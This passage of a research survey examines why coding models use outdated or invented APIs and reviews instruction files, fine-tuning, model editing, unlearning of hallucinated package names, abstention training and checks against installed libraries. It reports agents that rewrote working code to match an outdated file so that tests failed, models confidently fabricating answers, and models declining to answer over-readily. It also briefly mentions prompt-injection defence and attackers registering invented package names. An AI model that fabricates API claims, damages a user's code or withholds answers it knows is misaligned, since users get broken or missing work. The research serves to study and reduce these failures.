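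Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs. In 20 runs it rewrote existing code to match the outdated file, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed. In one project, it replaced a type called `Column` with plain text values, so the tests could no longer import `Column`.

Mohammadi and colleagues found an even stronger preference for written rules. In 39 runs, agents followed the project's written standard in every decision where it contradicted the code, even when it required worse practices, such as imprecise decimal numbers for money. In another comparison, they chose the better form in 100 percent of decisions with a correct standard, 33 percent with no standard and 0 percent with an outdated one, so deleting an outdated standard was better than keeping it.

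Xu and Wu attribute the pattern to how information reaches the model. The agent software presents the instruction file as a message from the user, and code as the output of a file-reading tool. Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions so that malicious text in a file or web page can't take control of an agent. The same training also gives an outdated instruction priority over current code.

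That is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation. In the tests by Mohammadi and colleagues, the standard was an ordinary file that the agents had to open, so it probably reached the models in the same way as the code. *CodeCrash* (2025) describes a case in which a function and a false comment about it were in the same piece of text. GPT-4o worked out the function's output correctly, step by step, but then gave a different answer that matched the comment. Models may give written explanations extra weight wherever they appear.

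False comments do not always have a large effect. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) tested bug-fixing models with comments that described the faulty code as if it were correct. The models performed the same as they did without comments, or slightly worse.

Models do not always follow accurate documentation either. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, older and mostly smaller models sometimes kept using an old API even though the prompt documented the new one. So an agent could follow an outdated instruction in one part of a task and ignore accurate documentation in another.

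Xu and Wu tested adding a sentence to the user's general instructions that told agents to follow the existing code if it disagreed with the documentation and to report each conflict. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2 to 91.4 percent. Neither agent rewrote existing code, and all 160 runs passed their tests.

In all 40 projects, however, the code was current and the instruction file was outdated, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the file were right. Suppose a team updates its instruction file to replace `tidebook.height` with `tidebook.level` before changing the code. An agent given the added sentence would probably keep writing `tidebook.height`.

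## Training on newer and version-labelled data

A change to the model's weights affects every later request, including those where nothing would have led the model to look up an API, while documentation in a prompt helps only with that request. This matters even for agents that can search, because, as *LibEvoBench* points out, they may write hundreds of API calls in a file in a single pass.

Training can also make a model less likely to use an outdated name. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, which may be why some models in *When LLMs Lag Behind* kept writing old calls despite having the new documentation. But the same weights hold everything else the model has learned, so training it on one function can change how it uses others.

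### Training on documentation or on examples

The simplest method is to continue ordinary training on newer text. *TiC-LM* (2025) benchmarks this approach. According to *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), the benchmark's models train on 114 snapshots of Common Crawl in date order, and the tests measure how well they adapt to recent text and how much they retain from earlier text. The test material includes NumPy and PyTorch documentation. However, a model that can predict a documentation page may still be unable to use the information on it.

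In *CodeUpdateArena*, Liu, Pandit and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could learn an API change through training and then use it without seeing it in the prompt. They had GPT-4 invent 161 changes to 54 functions in seven Python packages, so that no model could already have been trained on them. One change added a `reverse` parameter to NumPy's `argsort`, which finds the order that would sort a list. GPT-4 also wrote 670 programming problems suited to the changed functions.

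A solution counted as correct only if it passed every test with the changed function and failed at least one with the original function. Without the check against the original, a model could have succeeded by ignoring the change.

The researchers taught the models one change at a time. They trained each model either on the function's new documentation or on four solved problems, two that used the change and two about a different change. The test problems were always new. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

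| Model | No help | Documentation in the prompt | Trained on documentation | Trained on examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 4.4 | 6.7 | 4.3 | 22.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1 (6.7B) | 2.9 | 10.3 | 3.1 | 27.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 (7B) | 3.2 | 11.8 | 3.6 | 29.4 |

Training on the documentation had almost no effect, even though the same text helped when it was in the prompt. Training on examples worked much better. *In-Cell Learning* reports a similar result, with a model that memorized signatures but could rarely answer questions about them.

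Part of the gain came from practice with this type of problem. In a smaller test, DeepSeek-Coder v1.5's score rose from 2.6 to 9.6 percent after training only on examples of unrelated changes, and to 34.8 percent when the training included the relevant change.

Both kinds of training could damage other abilities. Training on documentation lowered the three models' HumanEval scores by 9 to 11 points each. Training on examples lowered CodeLlama's score by 23 points and DeepSeek-Coder v1.5's by 30, but raised DeepSeek-Coder v1's by 3. Stronger models may not need this training. With the documentation in its prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 58.7 percent of attempts, about twice the rate of the best of the trained models.

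### Learning to migrate old code

In *ReCode*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained models to convert code from one library version to another. They took API changes from the release notes of libraries such as NumPy and PyTorch. For each change, GPT-4 wrote an old and a new version of a short program, and experts checked the results. In each of about 2,000 training examples, the model received the old program and a description of the change, and had to produce the new program.

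The researchers compared supervised fine-tuning, which makes each token of the reference program more probable, with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes eight answers of its own, a formula scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more probable. An answer lost points if it did not follow the required format, and the program itself scored −2 if it was not valid Python. Otherwise the score was:

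program score = 3.5 × similarity − 1.5

Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how many edits would turn the program into the reference version. A perfect match scores 2, and a similarity of 0.8 scores 1.3. Scoring doesn't involve running the program, so a single wrong parameter lowers the score only slightly. But a formula that rewarded only exact matches raised one model's test results by just 1.1 points, while the similarity-based formula raised them by 7.4. This may be because often none of the eight answers matched exactly, so they all received the same score and training had no basis for preferring one over another.

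Wu and colleagues tested the models on a corrected version of CodeUpdateArena and on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed, with results for the better of two reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Model | Training | CodeUpdateArena | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 (7B) | none | 59.1 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 (7B) | supervised | 53.4 | 64.0 |
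| DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 (7B) | reinforcement | 63.6 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | none | 67.3 | 84.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | supervised | 69.4 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | reinforcement | 78.7 | 81.7 |

Reinforcement learning improved both models and did less damage to their general coding ability. However, the prompt always included the documentation for the change, so the models learned to use documentation better. The test can't show whether they stored any new API in their weights.

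The scoring was also more lenient than in the original benchmark. Wu and colleagues apparently counted any program that passed the tests, even if it did not depend on the change. That would explain why the untrained DeepSeek-Coder v1.5, given documentation in both cases, scored 59.1 percent here but only 11.8 percent under the stricter rule. Some of the improvement may therefore come from solutions that avoid the changed function.

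Migration examples may be hardest to find for the API changes where models most need them. *Bridge* (2026) collects pairs of old and new APIs automatically from the history of software projects. All the models it tested were much worse at naming the replacement for an old API when the change appeared only rarely in those projects.

### Labelling code with its library version

If each piece of code carries a version label, the model can learn to predict each token from both the preceding text and the version.

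In the earlier example of the renamed tide function, a calibrated model would give the new name, `tidebook.level`, a probability of about 10 percent. If the rename came in version 4.0 and every call in the training data were labelled with its library version, the model could learn to write `level` almost every time in a 4.0 project and `height` in a 3.0 project. The other training methods push the model towards one answer, which won't suit every project because many still use library versions several years old.

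Researchers have tried the same idea with dates. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) describes how Dhingra and colleagues trained a model to fill in hidden words using both the surrounding text and its date, to help it handle facts that change over time. A date is less useful for code, because a program written today may use a library from five years ago.

*LibEvoBench* built its test with a method that could also label training data. It selected public projects whose dependency files fixed an exact library version, then traced each call in the code to an API in that version. This leaves out projects that give no version or allow a range of them. Documentation can't always supply the missing label, because it may first list an API years after the library added it. PyTorch has included `torch.Size` since its earliest releases, but the official documentation did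 not list it until version 2.4, in July 2024.

Some code also has no single correct version label. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (2025) notes that some code may run under several versions, while other code fails only in specific ones. It adds that a model must work out which version a project uses before it can write suitable code. If the model gets this wrong, even perfectly labelled training data would not help.

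Stating a version in the prompt did not help, which *LibEvoBench* attributes to training on text from many versions with nothing to tell them apart. If that is right, labelling the training text by version could make version numbers in prompts more useful.

Direct tests of version labelling for APIs are hard to find. The clearest test would train two models on the same code, one with version labels and one without. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) evaluated models customized for version-specific code on tasks where both a deprecated API and its replacement worked. The best customized model solved 26.83 percent of the tasks with current APIs. Accepting deprecated APIs as well added only 4.88 points, so choosing outdated APIs explains little of the model's low score.

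### Editing one API at a time

Model editing changes a specific piece of a model's knowledge in a few seconds, without full retraining. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, tested ten editing methods on models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. They chose unfinished code that a model always completed with a deprecated API, then edited the model to use the replacement API.

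They then tested the edited model on the same code, on a reworded version of it, and on a different function that needed the same API. They also checked whether its completions of unrelated code had changed. The table shows the percentage of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's completions that had the right API name.

| Method | Same code | Reworded code | Different function | Unrelated code unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
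| No edit | 2.7 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 99.3 |
| MEMIT | 6.5 | 6.7 | 4.8 | 91.4 |
| GRACE | 97.8 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 99.2 |
| AdaLoRA | 98.1 | 89.5 | 71.4 | 49.2 |
| AdaLoRA-L | 98.2 | 90.8 | 74.3 | 88.1 |
| Automatic replacement | 97.8 | 84.4 | 97.2 | 99.2 |

MEMIT, which suits facts with a clear subject and object, such as the name of a country's president, rarely changed which API the model wrote. GRACE keeps its edits in a separate memory and applies them only when the new prompt closely resembles the original, so its edits worked on the same code but rarely on other code. Edits made with AdaLoRA, a form of fine-tuning, carried over to other functions but also changed half of the unrelated completions.

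Lin and colleagues developed AdaLoRA-L to reduce this damage. They measured how strongly each layer influenced the model's output of the API's name. They then edited only the layers that mattered mainly for the API they wanted to change, and left the layers that mattered for every API unchanged.

Automatic replacement edits the model's output without changing its weights. A program searches the output for deprecated names, substitutes the new name from a list, and has the model finish the line. It handled different functions best and left almost all unrelated code alone, but it needs an up-to-date list and slows the model down.

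Editing could have an advantage over automatic replacement when a change affects the arguments as well as the name. On the code used for the edit, AdaLoRA-L reproduced the whole correct line 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 22.8 percent for automatic replacement. On different functions, AdaLoRA-L's rate was only 21.4 percent, while automatic replacement's was still 22.8 percent. The edited model had apparently learned the right arguments for one piece of code but could not reliably apply them elsewhere.

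In *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025) checked whether edited models really used the new API. The team invented 140 changes to Python functions, such as new names and reordered parameters, and tested seven editing methods on three models of about seven billion parameters. With one fine-tuning method, CodeLlama solved 40 percent of the problems within five attempts, but only 17 percent by using the changed API correctly. It passed the tests for the other 23 percent by solving the problems another way.

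No method scored above 20 percent on problems that could be solved only with the changed API. All the scores on this test are multiples of 10 percent, so it probably included very few problems.

A model in regular use would need many edits. Chhetri and colleagues counted 196 API changes between versions 23 and 24 of Node.js, the JavaScript runtime. When they applied edits one after another to each of three models, four of the seven editing methods left every model unable to solve problems, including ones that involved no changed API. One model could only repeat "def", the Python keyword that begins a function. GRACE did best, probably because it leaves the original weights unchanged. Models edited with it still solved 81 to 95 percent of the unrelated problems.

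### Unlearning invented package names

Training can also make a false name less likely. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, used a method called adaptive unlearning to stop models from inventing Python packages. A model first answers programming prompts and lists the packages its code needs. A program then compares each name with a saved copy of PyPI's list and sorts the tokens into real package names, invented ones and everything else. Training minimizes a weighted sum:

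total loss = 1.00 × loss on real names + 1.25 × suppression loss on invented names + 1.00 × loss on other text

The loss on real names makes them more probable, while the suppression loss makes invented names less probable. The last part of the loss keeps the rest of the model's writing stable. In an early version without it, the model's coding ability fell severely. When a prompt stops producing invented names, the model rewords it and the process continues.

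For DeepSeek-Coder-7B, the share of package names that were invented fell from 21.2 to 2.6 percent, while its average score on four coding tests rose from 67.0 to 68.6 percent. For a model with 16 billion parameters, the share fell from 27.8 to 6.1 percent, but the average coding score also fell, from 77.4 to 73.2 percent.

These results probably overstate how well the method would work on new topics. The researchers trained the models on 20 prompts, chosen because they produced many invented names, and the 40 test prompts were rewordings of the same 20. The models learned to avoid invented names even when the wording changed, but they were not tested on unfamiliar tasks.

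The registry check only tests whether a name exists. In one example, training raised the probability of `wsgiref`, a module that users don't need to install because it comes with Python.

If someone has registered an invented name, the name passes the check, and training makes the model recommend a possibly malicious package more often. Nothing in the process reveals the mistake. Spracklen and colleagues advise checking the saved list for such packages before training. Using an older list would avoid recent attacks, but legitimate new packages would then count as invented, and the model would learn to avoid them.

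They suggest the method could also work with API specifications. Versions would make this harder, because a function that is missing from one version may exist in another. Suppressing the function's name everywhere would fix the error in projects that use the first version but cause new errors in projects that use the second.

### Whether learning new facts causes other errors

Training a model on unfamiliar facts can make it less accurate about familiar ones. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using Google's PaLM 2-S and factual questions, such as where a place is located. They classed a question as unknown if the model never answered it correctly over repeated attempts, then varied the share of unknown questions in the training set.

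The model learned the unknown answers much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, its accuracy on separate test questions fell. The researchers summarized the relationship with an equation:

accuracy (percent) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the fraction of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned to answer, and U is the same fraction for unknown examples. If half of the training examples are known and half unknown, the predicted accuracy is about 41 percent when the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones. The predicted accuracy falls to about 36 percent once the model has learned the unknown examples too.

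Stopping training early prevented most of the damage. When every training example was unknown to the model, it still correctly answered 95.6 percent of the test questions it had known most reliably if training stopped at its best point, but only 55.8 percent if training continued until it had learned every example. However, a model stopped early had learned few of the new facts, so early stopping is poorly suited to teaching a model a new API.

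*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a study in which learning a new fact made the words of its answer more probable even in unrelated contexts, which suggests how training on new facts can cause errors elsewhere. A model writing code could similarly use a newly learned function where it does not belong. *Gradual Learning* (2024) cites evidence that fine-tuning on facts a model already tends to know improves accuracy and preserves earlier knowledge, but this kind of training cannot teach the model a new function.

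All of this research concerns general facts. It is hard to find an experiment that teaches a model new APIs and then counts how many APIs it invents. The lower HumanEval scores in CodeUpdateArena and the changed completions after AdaLoRA edits are consistent with the idea that learning new APIs makes a model invent more of them, but the models may have become worse at coding in general.

### What training can do about each cause

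For rarely used APIs, which have few public examples, the evidence favours training on examples of use. CodeUpdateArena shows that another model can write these examples, provided someone can test them. A company could do this for its private libraries, but it would have to check the trained model's other abilities, since two of the three models in that study lost much of their general coding skill.

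Training can also replace an outdated name, but the model must be trained again for each new release, and repeated edits can ruin it. None of the editing or migration studies checked whether the trained model could still write the old call for a project that needed it. Version labels are meant to keep both the old and new calls available, but they have the least direct evidence of these approaches. For a simple rename, automatic replacement is safer than any of the model edits Lin and colleagues tested.

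No study seems to have tested directly whether training helps with faulty documentation. Judging by CodeUpdateArena, training on a wrong page would probably have little effect if the page contained only a description. But a wrong code example could teach the model a false call. A version label would not correct either error. Training like that in *ReCode* could make matters worse, because a model that follows documentation more closely will also follow any mistakes in it.

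## Training models to say they do not know

Developers can also leave a model's knowledge of APIs unchanged and train it to abstain, which means declining to answer or stating uncertainty instead of guessing. A programmer who reads "I'm not sure this parameter exists" can check before running the code. This works only if the model has some sign that it may be wrong and its training rewards acting on that sign.

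### Why a model guesses

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of the researchers and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different wrong dates. The researchers blame the way developers test models. Like most school exams, most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it.

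Suppose a test has 100 questions about API parameters. A model can reliably answer 60 of them and would guess right on a quarter of the other 40. It scores 60 if it abstains on those 40 and 70 if it guesses, but guessing also produces 30 false claims. A developer who uses this test to choose between a version that abstains and one that guesses will prefer the one that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues propose taking off points for errors and stating the penalty in the instructions. If a model should answer only when it is more than t confident, each error costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model with probability p of being right:

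expected score of answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Abstaining scores zero, so answering pays only if p is greater than t. The table shows the expected score at three values of p. (The paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 75 percent as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

| Confidence required | Penalty for an error | p = 0.8 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
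| 50 percent | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| 75 percent | 3 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −1.8 |
| 90 percent | 9 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.0 |

With a penalty of 3, the model that guesses on the 100-question test scores −20, while the one that abstains still scores 60.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. One of the nine is SWE-bench, which runs tests on a model's changes to real software. An agent that reports it could not confirm a function's name gets the same zero as one that invents the name. The researchers therefore want the established benchmarks to penalize wrong answers. They expect separate hallucination tests to have little influence while the main leaderboards reward guessing.

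### How much current models guess

The argument shows which strategy scores best on a test, but not that developers train models to follow it. If shared benchmarks fully explained why models guess, competing models should guess about equally often, but a test of factual knowledge suggests that they don't.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the test, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs. Its questions cover 42 topics in six fields, including software engineering, and have short, exact answers. One asks which type of error JavaScript throws when a program uses `delete` on `super.prop`. The models have no documentation or search tools, and the instructions tell them to abstain unless they are confident. The main measure of guessing is:

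hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions)

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer to 59 percent of the questions it did not get fully right, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) puts this rate at 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

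A model can lower its rate by knowing more or by abstaining more, so the rate alone doesn't show which model is most useful. The table shows estimates, based on the published scores, of how many questions out of 100 each of three models got right and wrong, and what each would have scored under different penalties.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
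| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 65 | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 58 | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 48 | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Claude Opus 5.5 scores highest if errors carry no penalty, Gemini 4 Carbon if the penalty is one or three points, and Gemini 4 Argon if it is nine. The models might have answered differently if their instructions had stated these penalties.

The right penalty for a wrong answer is hard to choose in programming. An invented function name that stops the program at once may waste only a minute, and a correct guess saves the programmer a search. Swapped arguments, as in PyTorch's least-squares function, can do far more harm when the code runs and gives a wrong result. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty depends on the application and its users, which is one reason they want tests to state it. A single model could then adjust to each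 threshold.

Developers seem able to change how much a model guesses without changing much of what it knows. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate fell from 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for its replacement, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. GPT-6.2 Astra's higher rate shows that newer versions do not always guess less. Grading may encourage guessing, but each company's training choices evidently matter too.

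Some of the incentives have also changed. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on this test counts for 10 percent of the company's overall ranking of models, and a low hallucination rate counts for 5 percent. The model in the 100-question example would earn 7 points by guessing (7 for accuracy and 0 for its hallucination rate) but 11 by abstaining (6 and 5). However, several other tests in the ranking still give no credit for abstaining, including Terminal-Bench 4.0, where an agent's work either passes the tests or fails.

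A test that rewards abstention can also rank a model highly when it gives no correct answers. The net score on AA-Omniscience subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so a model that always abstained would score zero. In 2025, that score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested, although all of them attempted at least 42 percent of the questions.

These results cover law, health, business and other fields as well as software, so they reflect a general tendency to guess and can't be used as rates of fabricated API claims. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest on the software questions in November 2025, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). A post on the Julia programming language's forum, *ArtificialAnalysis benchmarks*, compared scores by language. The best score for Julia was about as high as the best for Python, but leading models averaged much higher on Python. That gap is consistent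 with sparse coverage in training data, since Julia has far less public code. However, the score combines knowledge with declining to answer when unsure, so it doesn't show whether models were less confident in their Julia answers.

The test also has few questions that could reveal outdated knowledge. Its questions state version numbers where the answer depends on them, but fewer than 2 percent of the original 6,000 concerned facts first available in 2025. A model could score well by recognizing obscure facts, even if it never expressed doubt about a fact that had changed.

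### How developers train abstention

Ordinary fine-tuning can teach a model to abstain. Developers ask it many questions with known answers, several times each. They keep the correct answer as the training target for questions the model usually gets right. If it usually gets a question wrong, they add a statement of doubt to the target or replace the answer with an admission such as "I don't know which parameters this function accepts." Training on both groups should teach the model to link the admission with whatever its failures have in common, such as a weak memory of a function's name. *R-Tuning: Instructing large language models to say 'I don't know'* (2024) describes an early example.

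If a model is trained to say it doesn't know instead of being trained on the correct answer, it doesn't have to learn unfamiliar facts. Gekhman and colleagues found that learning such facts can make a model less accurate about familiar ones. But the model still can't write the API call.

Reinforcement learning can apply the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues directly. Suppose a model answers the same question eight times, and a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0. Training favours abstention if two of the eight answers are right, for an average of −0.5, and answering if six are right, for an average of 0.5. TruthRL (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make models more truthful.

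Developers can also train a model to state a probability with each answer. A suitable penalty is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model gets a certain kind of API call right 60 percent of the time. If it always states 90 percent, its average penalty is 0.33. If it always states 60 percent, the average is 0.24, the lowest it can achieve, so training to reduce the penalty favors accurate statements of confidence.

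All of these methods depend on an answer key. If the key comes from the version 3.0 documentation for the made-up tide library, it lists `tidebook.height` as correct. If the developers have since renamed the function to `tidebook.level`, training would reward the model for confidently stating the old name and treat the new one as an error. A mistake in the documentation would have the same effect.

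A model can abstain without saying "I don't know". *AbstentionBench* (2025), which found that reasoning models fail on unanswerable questions, also counts a response as an abstention if it expresses high uncertainty or points out a problem in the question. A programmer who asks for a package that does not exist needs the model to say so, but the models that Dasu and colleagues tested often gave no such warning.

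### Whether confidence identifies faulty code

A model can learn when to abstain only if something inside it differs between its right and wrong answers. Jain and colleagues found such a difference in the probabilities of function names on *CloudAPIBench*, but results for whole programs are less encouraging.

In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They ran each generated program against tests and averaged the probabilities the model had assigned to the program's tokens. BigCodeBench, unlike HumanEval+, requires functions from 139 libraries. The table gives the averages in percent.

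| Model | HumanEval+, passed | HumanEval+, failed | BigCodeBench, passed | BigCodeBench, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 96.2 | 95.6 | 94.3 | 95.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 95.1 | 94.3 | 91.3 | 90.9 |
| OpenCoder | 95.6 | 94.8 | 93.6 | 93.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 94.7 | 93.5 | 89.7 | 92.0 |

On HumanEval+, the models' confidence was only slightly higher for programs that passed than for those that failed. On BigCodeBench, CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder had higher confidence in programs that failed. For both of these models, none of the 10% of BigCodeBench programs with the highest confidence passed.

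The BigCodeBench results may not be a good measure of API knowledge. Qwen2.5-Coder passed 71.3 percent of HumanEval+, slightly more than DeepSeek-Coder, but only 8.2 percent of BigCodeBench, compared with DeepSeek-Coder's 20.6 percent. Such a large gap suggests that many of Qwen2.5-Coder's failures had a cause other than poor API knowledge, such as badly formatted answers, which a model can write with high confidence.

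Averaging a model's confidence over a whole program can also hide low confidence in a single name, which might account for three of 200 tokens. Rathnasuriya and Yang also looked at the least confident tenth of the tokens, with mixed results, but those tokens can include variable names and comments, where several choices are equally good. Jain and colleagues considered only the function's name, which may be why they found a more useful signal.

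Adjusting CodeLlama's token probabilities after the fact produced estimates that were realistic on average but gave almost no indication of which programs would fail. CodeLlama solved 46 percent of MBPP+, a set of introductory programming problems. Rathnasuriya and Yang used its past results to convert its token probabilities into estimated chances of passing, which lowered the Brier score from 0.459 to 0.248. But predicting a 46 percent chance for every program would also score 0.248.

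Later training can raise a model's confidence in both correct and incorrect code. OpenCoder's average confidence in failing MBPP+ programs rose from 87 to 92 percent after its developers trained it to follow instructions. Its confidence in passing programs rose by a similar amount, so the two groups were no easier to tell apart. Explicitly allowing the models to abstain did not reliably make them do so on programs that would fail.

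Comparing several programs for the same task may work better than inspecting one. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) measures how far apart the programs are in meaning, then accepts or rejects the best candidate based on that distance. For GPT-3.5 on LiveCodeBench, a high score on its best measure was a better sign of failure than high semantic entropy, an established measure of disagreement between answers. Their correlations with success were −0.62 and −0.24, respectively.

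LiveCodeBench consists of competitive programming problems, which mostly test algorithms. Fabricated API claims can be much more consistent than wrong answers to these problems. Many of the invented package names that Spracklen and colleagues studied reappeared every time they repeated the prompt, so comparing the answers would not have raised any doubt.

### The cost of needless refusals

A model that abstains too readily withholds correct code. Some abstention has little to do with whether the model can answer correctly. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added "Unknown" as a third option to true-or-false questions and found that accuracy dropped substantially. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated random word had a similar effect. The correct answer often remained in the model's written reasoning and internal activity, but the model did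 not give it as the final output.

The effect appeared after instruction training, grew with the difficulty of the questions and was weaker in larger models. True-or-false questions are far from ordinary programming, but the result shows that counting abstentions is a poor measure of honesty. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that one example can change when a reasoning model abstains. If abstention changes this easily, developers need to check that it changes on the questions the model would get wrong.

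For code, evaluating abstention means measuring the correct calls lost as well as the wrong calls avoided. Suppose a model would get 90 of 100 calls right, and training makes it abstain on 20 calls, including 8 of the 10 wrong ones. It avoids 8 wrong calls and loses 12 correct ones. If a correct call earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong call loses 1, the model's score falls from 80 to 76. If a wrong call loses 3 points, the score rises from 60 to 72. If the 20 abstentions were random, they would include only about two of the wrong calls and lower the score in both cases.

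### Doubt about rare and outdated APIs

There is fairly good evidence that a model's low confidence can flag rare APIs. Models gave lower probabilities to the names of rare cloud functions. Jain and colleagues used low confidence and a list of existing functions to trigger retrieval, and GPT-4o looked up documentation for 51 percent of rare functions but only 3 percent of common ones.

Outdated calls are harder to detect this way. In the earlier example of the renamed tide function, a calibrated model assigns the old name a probability of about 90 percent, well above a threshold of 75 percent, but the call fails every time in a project that uses the version with the new name. The probability reflects how often programmers have written the name, not whether it works in the user's version.

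Old code in a project could make a model more confident in an outdated call, since Wang and colleagues found that the probabilities a model assigns to calls depend on the surrounding code. But their study compared each old name with its replacement, and did not test whether models were as confident in outdated calls as in correct ones. A more direct test would use outdated and current functions that were equally common in the training data, and compare how often the model was uncertain about each.

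If an API function was renamed before the training cutoff, the model may have seen both names and a deprecation notice. Developers could ask the model about the current version of the API, find the old names it still gives, and train it to express doubt about them. It might then learn to doubt other functions that appeared in deprecation notices, even if it had forgotten their replacements.

Changes made after the cutoff leave no such clue. Two functions might appear equally often in the training data and in similar code. If the developers rename one of them a month after the cutoff, the model's weights stay the same, so they provide no basis for lower confidence in the renamed function than in the other one.

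The model could still learn how often libraries change. Suppose it remembers 100 functions exactly as they were at its cutoff, and developers have since changed five of them. It can at best state 95 percent confidence in each. If it answers only when its confidence is at least 90 percent, it answers all 100 questions and makes five false claims. If the threshold is 99 percent, it abstains on all 100 and withholds 95 correct answers. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it can't tell which five functions changed.

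A model could better judge whether its answer is reliable if the user specified a version. If its training data covers the tide library up to version 3.2, it can answer a question about 3.0 with confidence but should be less sure about 4.0. To teach this, developers could ask about the same function in versions before and after a change, then train the model to give the function call where it had been right and suggest checking the documentation where it had been wrong. Because the function would be equally familiar in both questions, the model would have to use the version number to decide which response to give. Testing it on libraries left out of this training would show whether it had learned a general rule or memorized a list of changes.

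This would be difficult for current models, which make little use of a version stated in the prompt and can be wrong about when their knowledge ends. A model that overestimated how much its knowledge covers would answer confidently in cases where it should check.

Even justified doubt about versions would be a poor reason to refuse to answer. Most functions in a new release still work as before. A model that looked up 100 functions would take longer but could give the programmer 100 correct calls.

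## Checking code against the installed library

Developers can check a model's code against the installed library it will use, without changing the model's training or the documentation it is given. For example, if a model writes `tidebook.next_high_tide(port)`, a program can search the installed copy of `tidebook`, a made-up tide library, for that function. The result doesn't depend on the model's memory or the documentation.

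Checking code against the installed library only shows whether it works with the version on the machine that runs the check. If an agent has version 4.0 of the library and the user's project runs 3.0, a call can pass every check and still fail in the user's project.

### Looking up package names

The simplest check is to look up a name in a list of known names. This can catch hallucinated packages, and *PackMonitor* (2026) does the lookup during decoding, while the model is still writing. But a listed name may belong to an attacker or to an unrelated project. *Names Can Hurt* (August 2026) therefore adds a classifier that examines the record of any package listed on PyPI, mainly checking whether it includes maintainers and a link to GitHub.

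Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, received 300 prompts, including 105 designed to draw out false names. When the detector flagged a package, the model tried again, and a larger Llama model took over if the retry failed. In the end, 228 prompts (76 percent) produced code with no flagged packages. The larger model succeeded on only 14 of the 85 prompts it received, often because it produced the same false names as the smaller one.

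Of the 179 flags, 90 concerned names already on PyPI, which the paper describes as squats or low-quality lookalikes. Checking only whether a name exists on PyPI would have passed all of them. However, the researchers did not inspect each package, and 54 of the 90 flags involved names that programs normally use to import real packages, including 36 for `pil`. Programs import the image-processing package Pillow as `PIL`, but PyPI also has a separate entry called `pil`, so the detector could flag a correct import, although installing `pil` would still be a mistake. The true share of invented names that someone has registered is therefore probably well below half.

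The detector has a table that matches module names to packages, but it uses the table only when PyPI has no entry for a name. If it also used the table for registered names, an attacker could register `cv2` and the detector would approve it. The rule prevents this but causes some false alarms.

### What type checkers find

Static analysis examines a program without running it. Type checkers, for example, work out what kind of object each variable holds and report calls that the object does not support. They can find an invalid call even in a line that no test runs.

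In an April 2026 study, Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested the type checkers Mypy and Pyright, along with a grammar of the calls each library accepts, which they generated from the descriptions inside the library. They applied all three to programs that six models had written for DS-1000, ODEX and BigCodeBench, leaving out the ODEX problems that need no library.

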